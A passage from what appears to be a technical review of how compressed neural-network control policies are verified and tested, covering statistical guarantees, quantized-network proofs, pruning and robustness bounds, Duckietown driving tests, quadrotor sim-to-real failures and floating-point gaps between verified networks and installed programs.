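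An example with a single input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, shows the gain from using Bernstein's inequality instead of Hoeffding's. The difference between the two networks' outputs lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that at least 13.9% of inputs are within the tolerance, and Bernstein's raises this minimum to 23.6%.

Both figures are far too low. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is below −0.556, which happens for 22.2% of inputs. The same two functions therefore guarantee that the tolerance is met for at least 77.8% of inputs. This direct calculation is harder for a network with thousands of inputs. The inequalities are more useful there, but they can still give a much weaker guarantee than the two functions support.

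An engineer could instead draw 459 inputs at random and run both networks on each. If the two outputs never differed by more than the tolerance, the engineer could be 99% confident that the same is true for at least 99% of inputs. An unrepresentative sample could make this conclusion wrong. SimCert's result does not carry that risk, but both methods depend on the assumed distribution of inputs.

SimCert also assumes that the inputs are independent. Suppose two inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, contribute equally to the error. Their sum exceeds 1.8 in 0.5% of cases if they are independent, but in 5% if they are always equal. Real inputs are often related. A vehicle close to a stop line is usually moving slowly, and neighbouring camera pixels tend to be similar. A share calculated under this assumption may therefore be too optimistic.

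Li and colleagues compared the two inequalities on the 45 ACAS Xu networks at tolerances of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. In most cases, Bernstein's inequality gave a narrower range for the share of inputs within the tolerance, and its advantage was clearest at 0.01. These results show how precise the method is, but not how closely any compressed ACAS Xu network follows its original or whether it gives the same advisories.

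Li and colleagues also pruned an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 units. They let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary and calculated the largest variation, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which they could still guarantee the tolerance.

| Share pruned | Tolerance η | Variation allowed, all inputs | Variation allowed, 99.99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 |
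| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.439 |

Allowing exceptions for one input in 10,000 increased the permitted variation by 9% to 20%, a modest gain for giving up a guarantee that covers every input. The rows do not isolate the effect of pruning, because the researchers loosened the tolerance as they pruned more. Adding layers also weakens the guarantee. For two handwritten-digit classifiers, the permitted variation at 99.99% fell from 0.032 with three layers to 0.017 with four.

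### Reusing parts of the old proof

An engineer who has to prove a property again after compression may be able to reuse part of the original proof. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) describes a verifier that records why each case in that proof was impossible and checks whether the same reasons apply to the compressed network.

In the example with the comfort limit, the verifier looks for an input at which the vehicle fails to brake. Each of the two ReLUs can be active or inactive, which gives four cases. h₁ is always active in the stated range because z is at least 0.646, so the verifier can rule out two of the cases by recording only that "h₁ inactive" is impossible. Such a record, with every unnecessary condition removed, is a minimal unsatisfiable core, the "MUC" in the tool's name.

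In the 8-bit network, z is at least 0.694, so the record remains valid and one check again rules out two cases. If a record is no longer valid, the verifier searches the cases that record covered. If the original network had a counterexample, the verifier starts its search near that counterexample.

Li and Li tested the method on quantized versions of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using two properties. In 17.4% of the proofs, all the recorded reasons remained valid, and in another 76.8%, at least 95% of the reasons did. Verification was on average 14.1 times faster than when the same solver started from scratch.

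The pruning experiment used eight small digit classifiers with 20% of their connections removed. At least 80% of the recorded reasons survived in 47.2% of the proofs, but no more than 20% survived in 16.7%. The average speed-up was 9.2 times, but in three cases the old proof misdirected the search and made it much slower.

Rounding changes each weight slightly, so most units remain active or inactive for the same inputs as before. Removing a connection can greatly change a unit's input and switch the unit on or off, which invalidates every recorded reason that depends on its state. Li and Li offer a similar explanation, but they quantized aircraft networks and pruned image classifiers, so their experiments do not isolate this effect.

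Li and Li measured the speed-ups against a plain solver they had built themselves, and they acknowledge that its overall speed may be unsatisfactory. The best current verifiers settle ACAS Xu queries quickly without reusing an old proof. Reuse would be more valuable for larger networks, where a new proof can take hours, but Li and Li have not tested it on them.

### Exact proofs for quantized networks

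Li and Li's formulas use the rounded weights but otherwise assume exact arithmetic. The installed network also rounds its intermediate values, and a proof that ignores this may reach the wrong conclusion. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) cites earlier work in which Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner built a network that met or violated a requirement depending on its numerical precision, and found the same effect in networks used in practice.

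A property can fail at one bit width and hold again at a lower one. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1, another weight is 0.6, and a property holds only while that second weight is at most 0.605. Rounding changes the second weight to 0.598 at 8 bits, 0.613 at 6 bits, 0.571 at 4 bits and 0.667 at 3 bits. The property therefore holds at 8 and 4 bits but fails at 6 and 3, so proving it at 8 and 4 bits would not show that it holds at 6.

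*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) found opposite patterns in networks for two classification tasks as the number of bits changed. The paper suggests that the affected properties were already close to failing, so any small change could reverse the result. In that case, the margin is smaller than η.

A property proved for the unquantized network also holds for the quantized one if its margin is larger than a bound on the difference between the two networks that includes all the rounding and clipping. Henzinger and colleagues conclude that verifying the unquantized network cannot provide any formal guarantee for the quantized one, which is true of the original proof alone but too strong when the engineer also has such a bound.

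Without such a margin, the engineer needs a proof that models the integer arithmetic exactly. An ordinary ReLU consists of two straight lines, which verifiers handle well. After rounding, it becomes a staircase with up to 256 levels for an 8-bit value. Methods based on linear inequalities work poorly on so many steps, so exact tools usually encode the arithmetic bit by bit and pass the problem to a logic solver.

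Henzinger and colleagues made this up to a thousand times faster by working out in advance which values were fixed, using no more bits per value than necessary and removing repeated calculations. But exact tools at that time still handled much smaller networks than ordinary verifiers did.

They also argued that verifying a quantized network is harder in principle than verifying an unquantized one. Verifying an unquantized ReLU network is NP-complete, whereas they proved that verifying a quantized one is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are harder than NP-complete ones, but nobody has proved it.

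This result has little bearing on an 8-bit policy, because the proof translates logic puzzles into networks whose numbers double in length with each additional variable of a certain kind. Twenty such variables require numbers of about a million bits. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that when the precision is fixed, the problem is NP-complete, the same complexity it has without quantization.

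Alsmann and colleagues attribute the earlier result to its richer language for stating properties, which can refer to individual bits. But their result for fixed precision also covers that language, so the unlimited length of the numbers must matter too. With the usual methods, exact verification is slower for quantized networks than for the originals, but at a fixed precision the problem is not in a harder complexity class.

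### From disagreement to lost reward

The comparisons so far concern single decisions. A common way to extend them to a whole run starts from how often the two policies choose different actions. Here d is the probability that the policies disagree at any given step of the reference policy's run, rather than a distance. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is again the discount on later rewards.

Start both policies in the same state and expose them to the same random events. Their runs are identical until the first disagreement. By step t, counting from zero, there have been t + 1 opportunities to disagree, so the probability that the runs have separated is at most (t + 1)d. In the worst case, the compressed policy earns nothing after that while the reference earns 1 at every step. The expected loss is therefore at most

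d(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = d/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and 2% disagreement, the bound on the loss is 0.02/0.0001 = 200. The highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so this bound gives no information. Capping each probability in the sum at 1 lowers the bound only to 79. The simple formula guarantees a loss of at most 5 only if the policies disagree no more than once in 2,000 steps.

Large losses of this kind can occur. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, and the reference policy never falls. If the compressed policy independently chooses a wrong action in 2% of steps, and any wrong action makes the robot fall for good, the compressed policy loses an average of 67 of the 100 available points.

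Most machines can recover from many wrong actions, but the formula does not account for this. The disagreement rate counts harmless and fatal changes of advisory equally. The first ACAS Xu network gave a different advisory from its table in about 2% of the stored situations, yet it had slightly fewer near-collisions than the table in simulation.

The formula is even less useful for continuous actions such as acceleration, where any rounding error counts as a disagreement. The 8-bit stopping policy's output differs slightly from the original's at almost every step.

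Some papers use "compressed policies" in a different sense. In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) train policies to use less information from their observations, rather than to have fewer or smaller weights. A policy that predicts its observations instead of seeing them loses at most R√(C/2) in return, where R is the highest possible return and C is the information used over the whole run.

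This bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ)², but it still loosens as the run gets longer because C adds up over time. If a policy uses 0.02 units of information per step, C reaches 2 after 100 steps, and the bound then permits a loss of the entire return.

### Whether pruning can reduce robustness

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, claim that removing weights never makes a policy less robust. They consider an attacker who can change each observation by up to ε. The robustness gap is the return without an attack minus the return under the worst attack. They prove that

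gap ≤ αcLε

Here α depends on the discount and the largest reward, and c depends on how the policy randomizes its actions. L limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in its input. It is the product of one factor per layer, each measuring the overall size of that layer's weights. Pruning sets weights to zero, which cannot increase any factor, so it never increases the bound.

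The theorem is correct about the bound, but the actual gap can still grow. At a distance of 10 metres and a speed of 8 m/s, the policy with the comfort limit brakes at 4 m/s², and a half-metre error in the distance leaves this command unchanged. If an engineer prunes the weight from h₂ to the output, L decreases because the output layer has one weight fewer. But the vehicle now brakes at 8.9 m/s², and the same distance error changes the command by 0.63 m/s². Pruning makes the policy more sensitive at this point because the removed weight was cancelling the effect of another.

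Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose, and that a tighter one based on local sensitivity does not always improve with pruning. With γ = 0.99, the random spread of 0.1 used in their experiments, and an attack of 0.05, the bound is about 3,950L times the largest reward. The gap cannot exceed 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only if L is below about 0.05. Their networks have hidden layers of 256 units, and a single layer of that size would typically contribute a factor of more than 10 to L.

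Removing every weight makes L zero and gives a perfect bound. The policy then ignores its observations, so no attack on them can affect it, but it is also useless. Pedley and colleagues account for this in a second result, which adds a term for the performance lost through pruning. That term is smaller when the removed weights are small and the policy's output is insensitive to them. It contains the same factor α, so it has the same problem as the bound on lost reward.

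The paper also reports experiments with three simulated walking robots, four pruning methods and four types of attack. The policies were pruned gradually during training, so the remaining weights could adapt. The theorem does not cover that process, since it assumes the remaining weights are the same in the original and pruned networks.

For each robot and method, Pedley and colleagues reported the pruning level with the best combined performance across tests with and without attacks. At those levels, the average return under attack was 13% to 37% higher than without pruning in 11 of the 12 combinations of robot and method, and 10% lower in the other. Choosing the level after seeing the results probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

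The results are less favourable for the worst of the five training runs. The table shows that run's average return across the attacks, scaled so that the unpruned baseline is 1. Saliency pruning removes the weights with the smallest estimated effect on the training objective.

| Pruning method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 0.92 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Smallest weights, which can later return | 0.83 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
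| Saliency | 0.96 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Random | 1.06 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

Seven of the 12 results are below the baseline, and one is only 22% of it. If the baseline is an average over several runs, some of the shortfall is ordinary variation between runs. Even so, the table does not support the paper's claim that the gains persist across training runs. A company installs one policy, so an average improvement over five policies is of little use if it has the worst one.

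In their experiments, Pedley and colleagues removed individual weights rather than whole units. Removing a whole unit has the same effect as removing all its outgoing weights, so the theorem also applies to unit pruning, but they leave experiments on it to future work.

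## Testing small policies in operation

The bounds on lost reward are usually too loose to show that a compressed policy still works, so engineers have to test it by letting it control the system. Irfan and colleagues tested ten versions of one driving policy in a simulator and found that how closely a version's actions matched the original's was a poor predictor of how well it drove. Engineers can instead train a small policy from the start, which leaves only one network to test. Cao and colleagues did this, but two of their policies passed a statistical test in simulation and then crashed on a real quadrotor.

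### Ten versions of one driving policy

Irfan and colleagues used Gym-Duckietown, a simulator of small robot cars in a model town. A detector and filters turn the camera images into 29 numbers, including the distance to the stop line, the likely position of a pedestrian and whether the car still has to stop. The policy uses these numbers to choose a speed of up to 0.4 metres per second and a rate of turn. The researchers compressed only the policy network and left the detector and filters unchanged.

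There were five driving tasks:

1. Follow the lane around a small loop.
2. Follow the lane around a larger loop.
3. Drive the larger loop while pedestrians cross.
4. Drive the larger loop with a stop sign, where the car must stop, wait and set off again.
5. Drive the larger loop with both pedestrians and a stop sign.

Each version drove each task eight times, for 400 runs in total. All versions faced the same eight sets of random conditions, so none had an easier test.

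The researchers fixed the pass rules before they had any results. The rules covered collisions, distance to pedestrians, lane keeping, stop violations, progress and whether the car set off again after stopping. To pass the task, a version had to meet an absolute requirement on every measure and be no more than a set margin worse than the original policy on any of them.

Pruning reduced each of the two hidden layers from 256 units to 64, which cut the network's weights and biases from 73,986 to 6,210. The table shows how the compressed versions performed.

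| Version | Units per layer | Bits | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded after training | 256 | 8 | All five |
| Pruned | 64 | 32 | None |
| Pruned, then rounded | 64 | 8 | None |
| Pruned, distilled on task 5 | 64 | 32 | 4 and 5 |
| Pruned, distilled on task 5, rounded, then retrained with rounding | 64 | 8 | 4 and 5 |
| Pruned, distilled on all tasks | 64 | 32 | All five |
| Same network, stored at lower precision | 64 | 16 | All five |
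| Same network, rounded after training | 64 | 8 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Same network, retrained with rounding | 64 | 8 | 1, 2 and 3 |

The pruned network completed three of its eight runs on each of the first two tasks and none on the third. On the fourth task, it drove over the stop line every time.

The researchers then used distillation, training the pruned network to imitate the original. With examples from task 5 alone, the pruned network completed every run of tasks 4 and 5 but no runs of the other three, even though task 5 looks like the hardest version of the same drive. This may be because every example came from a road with a stop sign, so the network never learned what to do without one. With 62,176 examples spread across all five tasks, it passed every task. The original network and the training settings were the same in both cases, so the choice of examples probably made the difference.

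This restored network lost two tasks again when the researchers converted it to 8-bit integers. On task 4 it completed three of eight runs. In the other five, it stopped correctly at the line but then stayed there until time ran out. A test that counted only collisions and stop violations would have missed these failures.

Quantization-aware training, which applies the rounding during training, led to the opposite fault. The policy trained this way drove through the stop line in four of eight runs on task 4 and seven of eight on task 5.

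The conversion to 8 bits also saved very little time. On the test computer, the restored network took 19.4 microseconds per decision at 32 bits and 12.9 at 8 bits, while the camera processing took far longer than either. The 16-bit version was 26% slower than the 32-bit one because the processor had no fast way to calculate with 16-bit numbers. But it needed half as much memory as the 32-bit version and could still perform all five tasks.

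### Why similar actions can lead to different driving

The researchers also measured how closely each version's actions matched the original's. On similarity alone, the version that drove through stop lines would have ranked above the one that stopped and stayed there, although it drove more dangerously. The unpruned 8-bit version passed all five driving tasks but would have failed the similarity test.

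A tiny difference in output can keep the stopping vehicle from ever setting off again. Suppose it has stopped, and the reference policy commands an acceleration of 0.015 m/s². The vehicle creeps forward, the policy's inputs change and the command grows. Suppose also that an 8-bit version can output only values from −5 to 5 m/s², in steps of about 0.04. It rounds 0.015 to zero, so the vehicle does not move, and the policy receives the same inputs and commands zero at every later step.

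The two policies differ by only 0.015 m/s² when setting off, but one drives on and the other does not. During braking, an error of that size would barely change where the vehicle stops. Averaging the error over all recorded actions hides the problem because setting off takes up only a small part of a drive.

Something similar may have happened in the simulator. The stuck network commanded a speed of exactly zero about 0.2 metres before the line, and repeated runs gave bit-identical results. The other 8-bit version was commanding 0.077 m/s as it crossed the line, when it should have been stationary. Irfan and colleagues suggest that small changes near the boundary between stopping and driving have large consequences, but do not claim to have found the mechanism.

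A large measured difference in actions can also be harmless. One of the similarity measures compares only how the turning commands rank from sharpest left to sharpest right. On a straight road these commands are all close to zero, so slight rounding can scramble their ranking. This need not affect the drive, because the closed loop corrects the small steering errors.

Measuring how closely a compressed policy matches the original is a useful quick check during development. If the difference between the two has a proven bound, and the original's safety proof leaves a large enough margin, the proof can carry over to the compressed policy. Without both, a high similarity score is not a reason to accept the compressed policy.

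### Recommendations for release, and the evidence behind them

Irfan and colleagues make three recommendations to engineers who compress a driving policy:

- Test the policy in operation after every stage of compression, not only at the end.
- Treat the examples used for distillation as part of the safety evidence, and check that they cover the intended use as carefully as the test scenarios do.
- Always include scenarios in which the vehicle has to stop and set off again.

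Testing every stage shows which step to change, though it does not by itself make the final policy safer. Without the 32-bit result, an engineer might have blamed pruning for the car's failure to restart and added more units, when keeping 16 bits would have been enough.

The third recommendation needs a qualification. The 8-bit version distilled and retrained on task 5 has no recorded failure on the two stop-sign tasks, so a small 8-bit network can learn to stop and restart. But this version failed the other three tasks, and an engineer who tested only stopping and restarting would have approved a car that could not follow its lane.

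The failures in this study are stronger evidence than the passes. On task 4, the restored 32-bit network completed all eight runs, while its 8-bit conversion failed in five of the same eight conditions. If the two were equally good, all five differences would favour the 32-bit network only about 3% of the time. But a version that fails in 10% of runs still has a 43% chance of completing eight in a row. Even 40 successes out of 40 would show only that the failure rate over an equal mix of the five tasks is below about 7%, at 95% confidence.

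The eight runs also all use the same trained network. Repeating the distillation with a different random start, or using a different sample of data to set the 8-bit grid, might produce a network that restarts properly. The study therefore shows that 8-bit conversion caused this fault in one network, but not that it usually does.

It is also unclear why the unpruned network still worked after the conversion when the pruned one did not. The pruned network was smaller and, unlike the unpruned one, had been distilled, and either difference could be the reason. Distilling a network with 256 units per layer and then rounding it would help to show which.

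All the results come from one policy and one simulator of toy-sized cars. The researchers say that larger policies may respond differently and that they have not tested any version on a real road. The main lesson still holds, because one counterexample is enough to show that similar actions do not guarantee similar driving.

### Earlier findings on 8-bit policies

The outlook for quantized policies seemed better in 2019. In *QuaRL*, Lam, Chitlangia and colleagues (2019) tested quantization on Atari games and simulated control tasks, using several learning algorithms and network types, and found that policies could run at 8 bits with little or no loss of reward. *BitRL* (2026), a paper about running language models as policies on small devices, summarises the result as less than 5% loss of performance at 6 to 8 bits.

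Lam and colleagues had thought the opposite was plausible, because an error in one state can carry over into the next. They attribute the good results to the random noise that reinforcement learning often adds to a policy's actions to make it explore. A policy that has learned to succeed despite this noise, they argue, can also tolerate rounding errors.

The Duckietown results agree with this for the original network, which was trained with reinforcement learning and passed every task at 8 bits. The pruned network got its final weights by learning to copy the original's actions, without exploration noise. That may have made it less tolerant of rounding, but nobody has tested this explanation.

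*QuaRL* (2019) reports reward, which can hide rare failures, while Irfan and colleagues checked each task against safety rules. The *QuaRL* result is therefore a reason to try 8 bits first, but not evidence that a particular 8-bit policy is safe.

### Searching for a small policy directly

Cao and colleagues avoided compression by searching for networks that were small from the start. All had two hidden layers, with 2 to 32 units in each. The largest quadrotor network had about 1,600 weights and biases, roughly a quarter as many as the pruned driving policy.

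Their search method, an evolution strategy, does not need to calculate how each weight affects the result. It makes pairs of copies of the current network, adds random noise to the weights of one copy and subtracts the same noise from the other. It runs both in a simulator and scores them, with a penalty for breaking safety limits. Then it moves the weights towards the better copy in each pair:

θ ← θ + (α/t) Σ (h₊ − h₋)ζ

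Here θ is the list of weights, ζ is the noise, h₊ and h₋ are the scores of the two copies, t is the number of copies and α sets the step size. If adding the noise gave a better score than subtracting it, the weights move in the direction of the noise. The search concentrates on the scenarios where the current policy does worst.

When a policy meets every limit in its training scenarios, a statistical check runs it in new random ones. If it fails in any of them, the program adds those scenarios to the training set and resumes the search. Esposito, Leva and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees*, combined simulation, search and statistical checking to design conventional control systems. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, adapted the approach to neural networks.

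Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, added a way to enlarge the set of starting states. The method begins with a small region in which a conventional controller is provably stable in a simplified model. After each successful check, the method extends the region in one direction and tries to adapt the policy to it. It stops when it cannot extend the region.

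Cao and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning. They also tried residual policies, in which the network adds a correction to the output of a conventional linear controller. The table shows how many of the five network sizes passed the check, with both p and δ at 1%. The frequency is the number of decisions per second.

| Method | Cart and pole, 50 Hz | Cart and pole, 100 Hz | Quadrotor, 50 Hz | Quadrotor, 100 Hz |
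|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Reinforcement learning, residual | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Evolution strategy | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Evolution strategy, residual | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The policies from reinforcement learning had an easier check, because they only had to stay safe in the initial region. But they were trained with far less computing time, about three hours on one processor core. The evolution strategy used up to 1,000 cores, for one to four hours on the cart and pole and sometimes more than ten hours on the quadrotor. It also learned from the scenarios in which earlier versions of the policy had failed the check. The table is therefore evidence for the procedure as a whole, but it does not show that evolution strategies are better than reinforcement learning with the same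 resources.

Larger policies from reinforcement learning often fail this kind of check too. *SMC-ES* applied it to 25 publicly available policies for simulated walking robots, and only six passed. The check rejects a policy after a single failure, so some of the other 19 may have failure rates below 1%.

### Whether the certificate allows for repeated checks

The search keeps testing new policies until one passes, and this repeated testing calls for the Bonferroni correction. *SMC-ES* does not correct for the number of rounds. Its algorithm uses the same p and δ in every round, and its proof covers only a single check. Each enlargement of the region adds another check.

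Curcio, Cao and Caccamo start each check from scratch and claim the guarantee only for the final policy. This prevents earlier successes from counting towards the new policy, but it does not correct for the number of attempts.

In practice, the checks may be long enough to make up for this. By the earlier formula, a single check needs 459 runs without a failure, but *SMC-ES* reports that its successful policies passed well over 1,000 in a row. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 runs in a row. After 230 checks of that length, the total chance of a wrong acceptance would still be below 1%.

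If Cao and colleagues used checks of the same length, their stated confidence is probably justified. They do not report how many runs or rounds each policy needed, so a reader cannot confirm that. An assessor should ask for both numbers.

When the search has finished, the engineer can also freeze the policy and test it once more in 459 new scenarios. If the engineer plans this test in advance and runs it only once, the result needs no correction, however long the search took.

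### Passing in simulation and crashing in flight

All 20 residual policies from the evolution strategy passed the statistical check, which was the best record. For each task and frequency, Cao and colleagues chose the policy of each type that had performed best in simulation and tried it on the real machine. The quadrotor had to fly from point to point inside a cage 4 metres square and 2.5 metres high.

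The residual policies crashed at both 50 and 100 Hz. The ordinary policies, which had done slightly worse in simulation, completed the course at both frequencies. If the 1% limit had applied to the real flights, the probability of two crashes in two independent flights would have been at most one in 10,000. The certificate was probably correct for the simulator, but it did not apply to the real aircraft.

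Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the linear controller inside the residual policies. Its designers derive it from an approximate model of the aircraft, and it performs much worse when the real aircraft differs from that model. In the quadrotor manufacturer's more detailed simulator, where the simulated aircraft differed little from the model, the residual policy flew better than the ordinary one.

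The linear controller may not fully explain the failure. In the flight tests by Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, a controller of the same kind completed a similar course on its own in normal conditions and failed only when a large fan disturbed the aircraft. The network's corrections had been tuned to the simulated quadrotor, so they may have made the real one fly worse. Flying the residual policy with its corrections gradually reduced to zero could show which part was at fault.

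Results on the cart and pole were similar but less pronounced. The residual policies kept oscillating, and the only ordinary reinforcement-learning policy to pass the check was severely unstable on the real machine. Only the ordinary policies trained with the evolution strategy balanced the pole reliably at both frequencies.

Training with noise does not remove this gap. Cao and colleagues added random errors of about 5% to the sensor readings and 1% to the motor commands, but these errors averaged zero. Over 100 steps, independent errors of 1% average out to about 0.1%. If the real motors always deliver 10% less thrust than the model predicts, that error does not average out. A better test would also vary properties such as mass, thrust and delay between runs, keeping them constant within each run.

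The size of the region in which a policy passes the check does not reliably predict whether the policy will fly successfully either. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo propose this size as a measure of readiness, partly because quadrotor policies that had passed only in the small initial region failed in the manufacturer's simulator. The final policies, which had passed in a region 224 times as large, flew successfully. (If 224 refers to volume, the region was only about 57% longer in each of its 12 dimensions, on average.) But in the later experiments at 50 Hz, the residual policies had larger regions on average than the ordinary ones, and the selected residual policy was the one that crashed.

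Testing in a second simulator can reveal a bad policy, as it did for those early quadrotor policies. But engineers cannot approve a policy on that basis alone, because the second simulator may share the first one's mistakes or introduce its own. Before putting a policy into use, they also need to test it on the real machine, starting where a failure would do little harm.

Such tests can be practical for a small drone. Showing a failure rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence would take 459 flights without a failure, or about 38 hours of flying at five minutes each. Wind, load and battery charge would have to vary across the flights as they do in real use. For a car or a surgical robot, running this many dangerous tests may be impossible, so the developer also needs evidence that the simulator predicts the real machine's behaviour.

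### Choosing between compression and a small policy

Compression makes sense when a large policy already works and has to handle varied tasks. The engineer should compress it no further than the hardware requires. In the Duckietown study, the unpruned 8-bit network needs about 74 kilobytes for its weights and biases, and it passed every task without retraining. If the computer has room for this network, pruning it adds risk for little benefit.

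If the unpruned 8-bit network's 74 kilobytes is too much, the pruned 16-bit network needs only about 12. It also passed every task, but it must be distilled using examples from all of them. Reducing the number of bits further may be worthwhile if the processor handles only integers, but the engineer should expect to repeat all the driving tests and may have to return to a larger network.

Training a small policy directly is more attractive when the machine's state consists of a few numbers, a good simulator exists and the developer has enough computing time. The developer then has no reference network to compare with and no output tolerance to justify. The test results apply to the weights deployed on the machine, provided nobody rounds them after testing. Cao and colleagues plan to include quantization in the search itself, so that the check would cover the low-precision network.

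The method is less proven for policies with many inputs or several tasks. A distilled network with 6,210 weights and biases was able to perform all five Duckietown driving tasks, but it is unclear whether a direct search would find such a network without a teacher.

An engineer could also combine the two approaches, although neither group has tried it. The engineer would distil a large policy into a small one, then start the search from the small network and keep adding the scenarios in which it fails. This might need less computing time than starting from random weights, and the final check would apply to the network that the search produced.

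If both approaches produce a policy that fits the hardware and passes in simulation, the engineer should compare the two policies on the real machine before choosing one. The quadrotor experiments show that the ranking in simulation can be wrong.

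## Checking and guarding the installed program

Simulation tests and proofs about weights usually cover the network as engineers trained or compressed it. The machine runs a program that other software has produced from that network, and the program's outputs can differ from the network's. Engineers therefore need evidence about the program itself, including how quickly it responds. They can also add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the policy as it runs and overrides it when the machine comes too close to breaking a safety condition.

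### Why the program can differ from the network

After training, a conversion tool rewrites the network for the target computer and may merge layers or round weights. A compiler then turns the result into machine instructions. The compiler may reorder sums, or combine a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. On a chip that does many additions in parallel, their order can change from one run to the next.

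In exact arithmetic, the order would not matter. But floating-point numbers keep only a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds after every operation. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic gives

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

If a vehicle brakes only when this sum exceeds 0.6, whether it brakes depends on the order of addition. The error can be much larger when big numbers cancel. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

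Many verifiers do not model this rounding accurately. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found images that image classifiers misclassified when run, even though a verifier had ruled out these errors. The images lay very close to a decision boundary. Rounding errors also differed between programs that ran the same network.

Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that correctly bounds the output of a network computed in exact arithmetic may still fail to bound the program's output. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and none of the verifiers they tested detected this dependence. An engineer who receives a network from an untrusted supplier therefore cannot rely only on a proof about its weights.

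For a policy trained in good faith, a margin in the proof may be enough to cover rounding error. The stopping vehicle's policy with the comfort limit brakes at 1.29 m/s² or more in the range covered by the proof. Each 32-bit operation has a rounding error of less than one part in ten million, so the total error from that network's few operations is smaller than the margin. A larger network needs a calculated bound on the error. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, 2025) first proves that a system stays safe if the policy's output is off by up to a stated amount. A tool then generates fixed-point code (code that uses scaled integers) whose rounding error is below that amount.

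### Running the program on every input

Policies with few inputs allow a more direct check. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, round every sensor reading to a grid, as Bak and Tran did, so engineers can run the real program on every possible input. Running the real program means the check accounts for any errors from conversion, compilation and rounding.

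Suppose the grid for the stopping vehicle covers distances up to 50 metres and speeds up to 20 metres per second, both in steps of 0.1. It then has 501 × 201 = 100,701 inputs. The rounding changes the braking command by at most 0.19 m/s².

Jia and Rinard tested the method on a version of HorizontalCAS with five inputs and 860,672 grid points. One processor core evaluated a small network at every grid point in 0.38 seconds and a larger network in 0.87 seconds. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's interior, took 171 seconds to check a single property of the larger network. Jia and Rinard's method had to check only 60 grid points for that property, which took 0.002 seconds. In operation, the rounding step added about 2% to the running time.

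These tests ran on a workstation, which processed many inputs at once. A program that handles one input at a time may add numbers in a different order, so the final check should use the installed program on the target chip, or an exact simulation of it. The program must also always give the same answer for the same input.

Rounding the inputs changes nothing at the grid points, where the two networks gave the table's advisory in 96.9% and 98.5% of cases. Between grid points, the network's output can no longer change smoothly. The grid's angles are 9 degrees apart, so the rounded direction to an intruder can be off by up to 4.5 degrees. At 10,000 feet, that shifts the intruder's apparent position sideways by about 785 feet, more than the 500 feet that defines a near-collision. Jia and Rinard consider the loss acceptable because the original table also used the nearest grid point and performed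 well in simulation.

A finer grid reduces this error but takes longer to check, and every extra input multiplies that time. At the small network's speed, checking five inputs with 40 values each would take 46 seconds. Checking twelve such inputs, enough to describe a quadrotor's state, would take about 240,000 years. The method is therefore impractical for the 29-input driving policy or for camera images unless the grid is extremely coarse.

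### Keeping table entries where the network is wrong

A check of this kind can also show where a network needs correcting. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) combined neural networks with part of the ACAS Xu table in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divided the possible situations into small boxes with table entries at the corners, then used verifiers to check whether every advisory the network could give in a box matched the table's advisory at one of that box's corners.

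If the verifiers could not confirm this for a box, the system kept the table entries for that box. In flight, a module checks whether the current situation falls in one of the stored boxes. If it does, the system uses the table. Otherwise, it uses the network.

The full table needs about 4 gigabytes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that one version of the hybrid needed about 122 megabytes for its networks and 162 kilobytes for the stored boxes, about 97% less than the full table. It is unclear why the networks took up so much space, since the 45 original networks also have 50 units per layer and need only 2.4 megabytes. The analysis covered one pair of aircraft speeds and only situations in which the aircraft had already lost vertical separation, so a full version would have to store more boxes.

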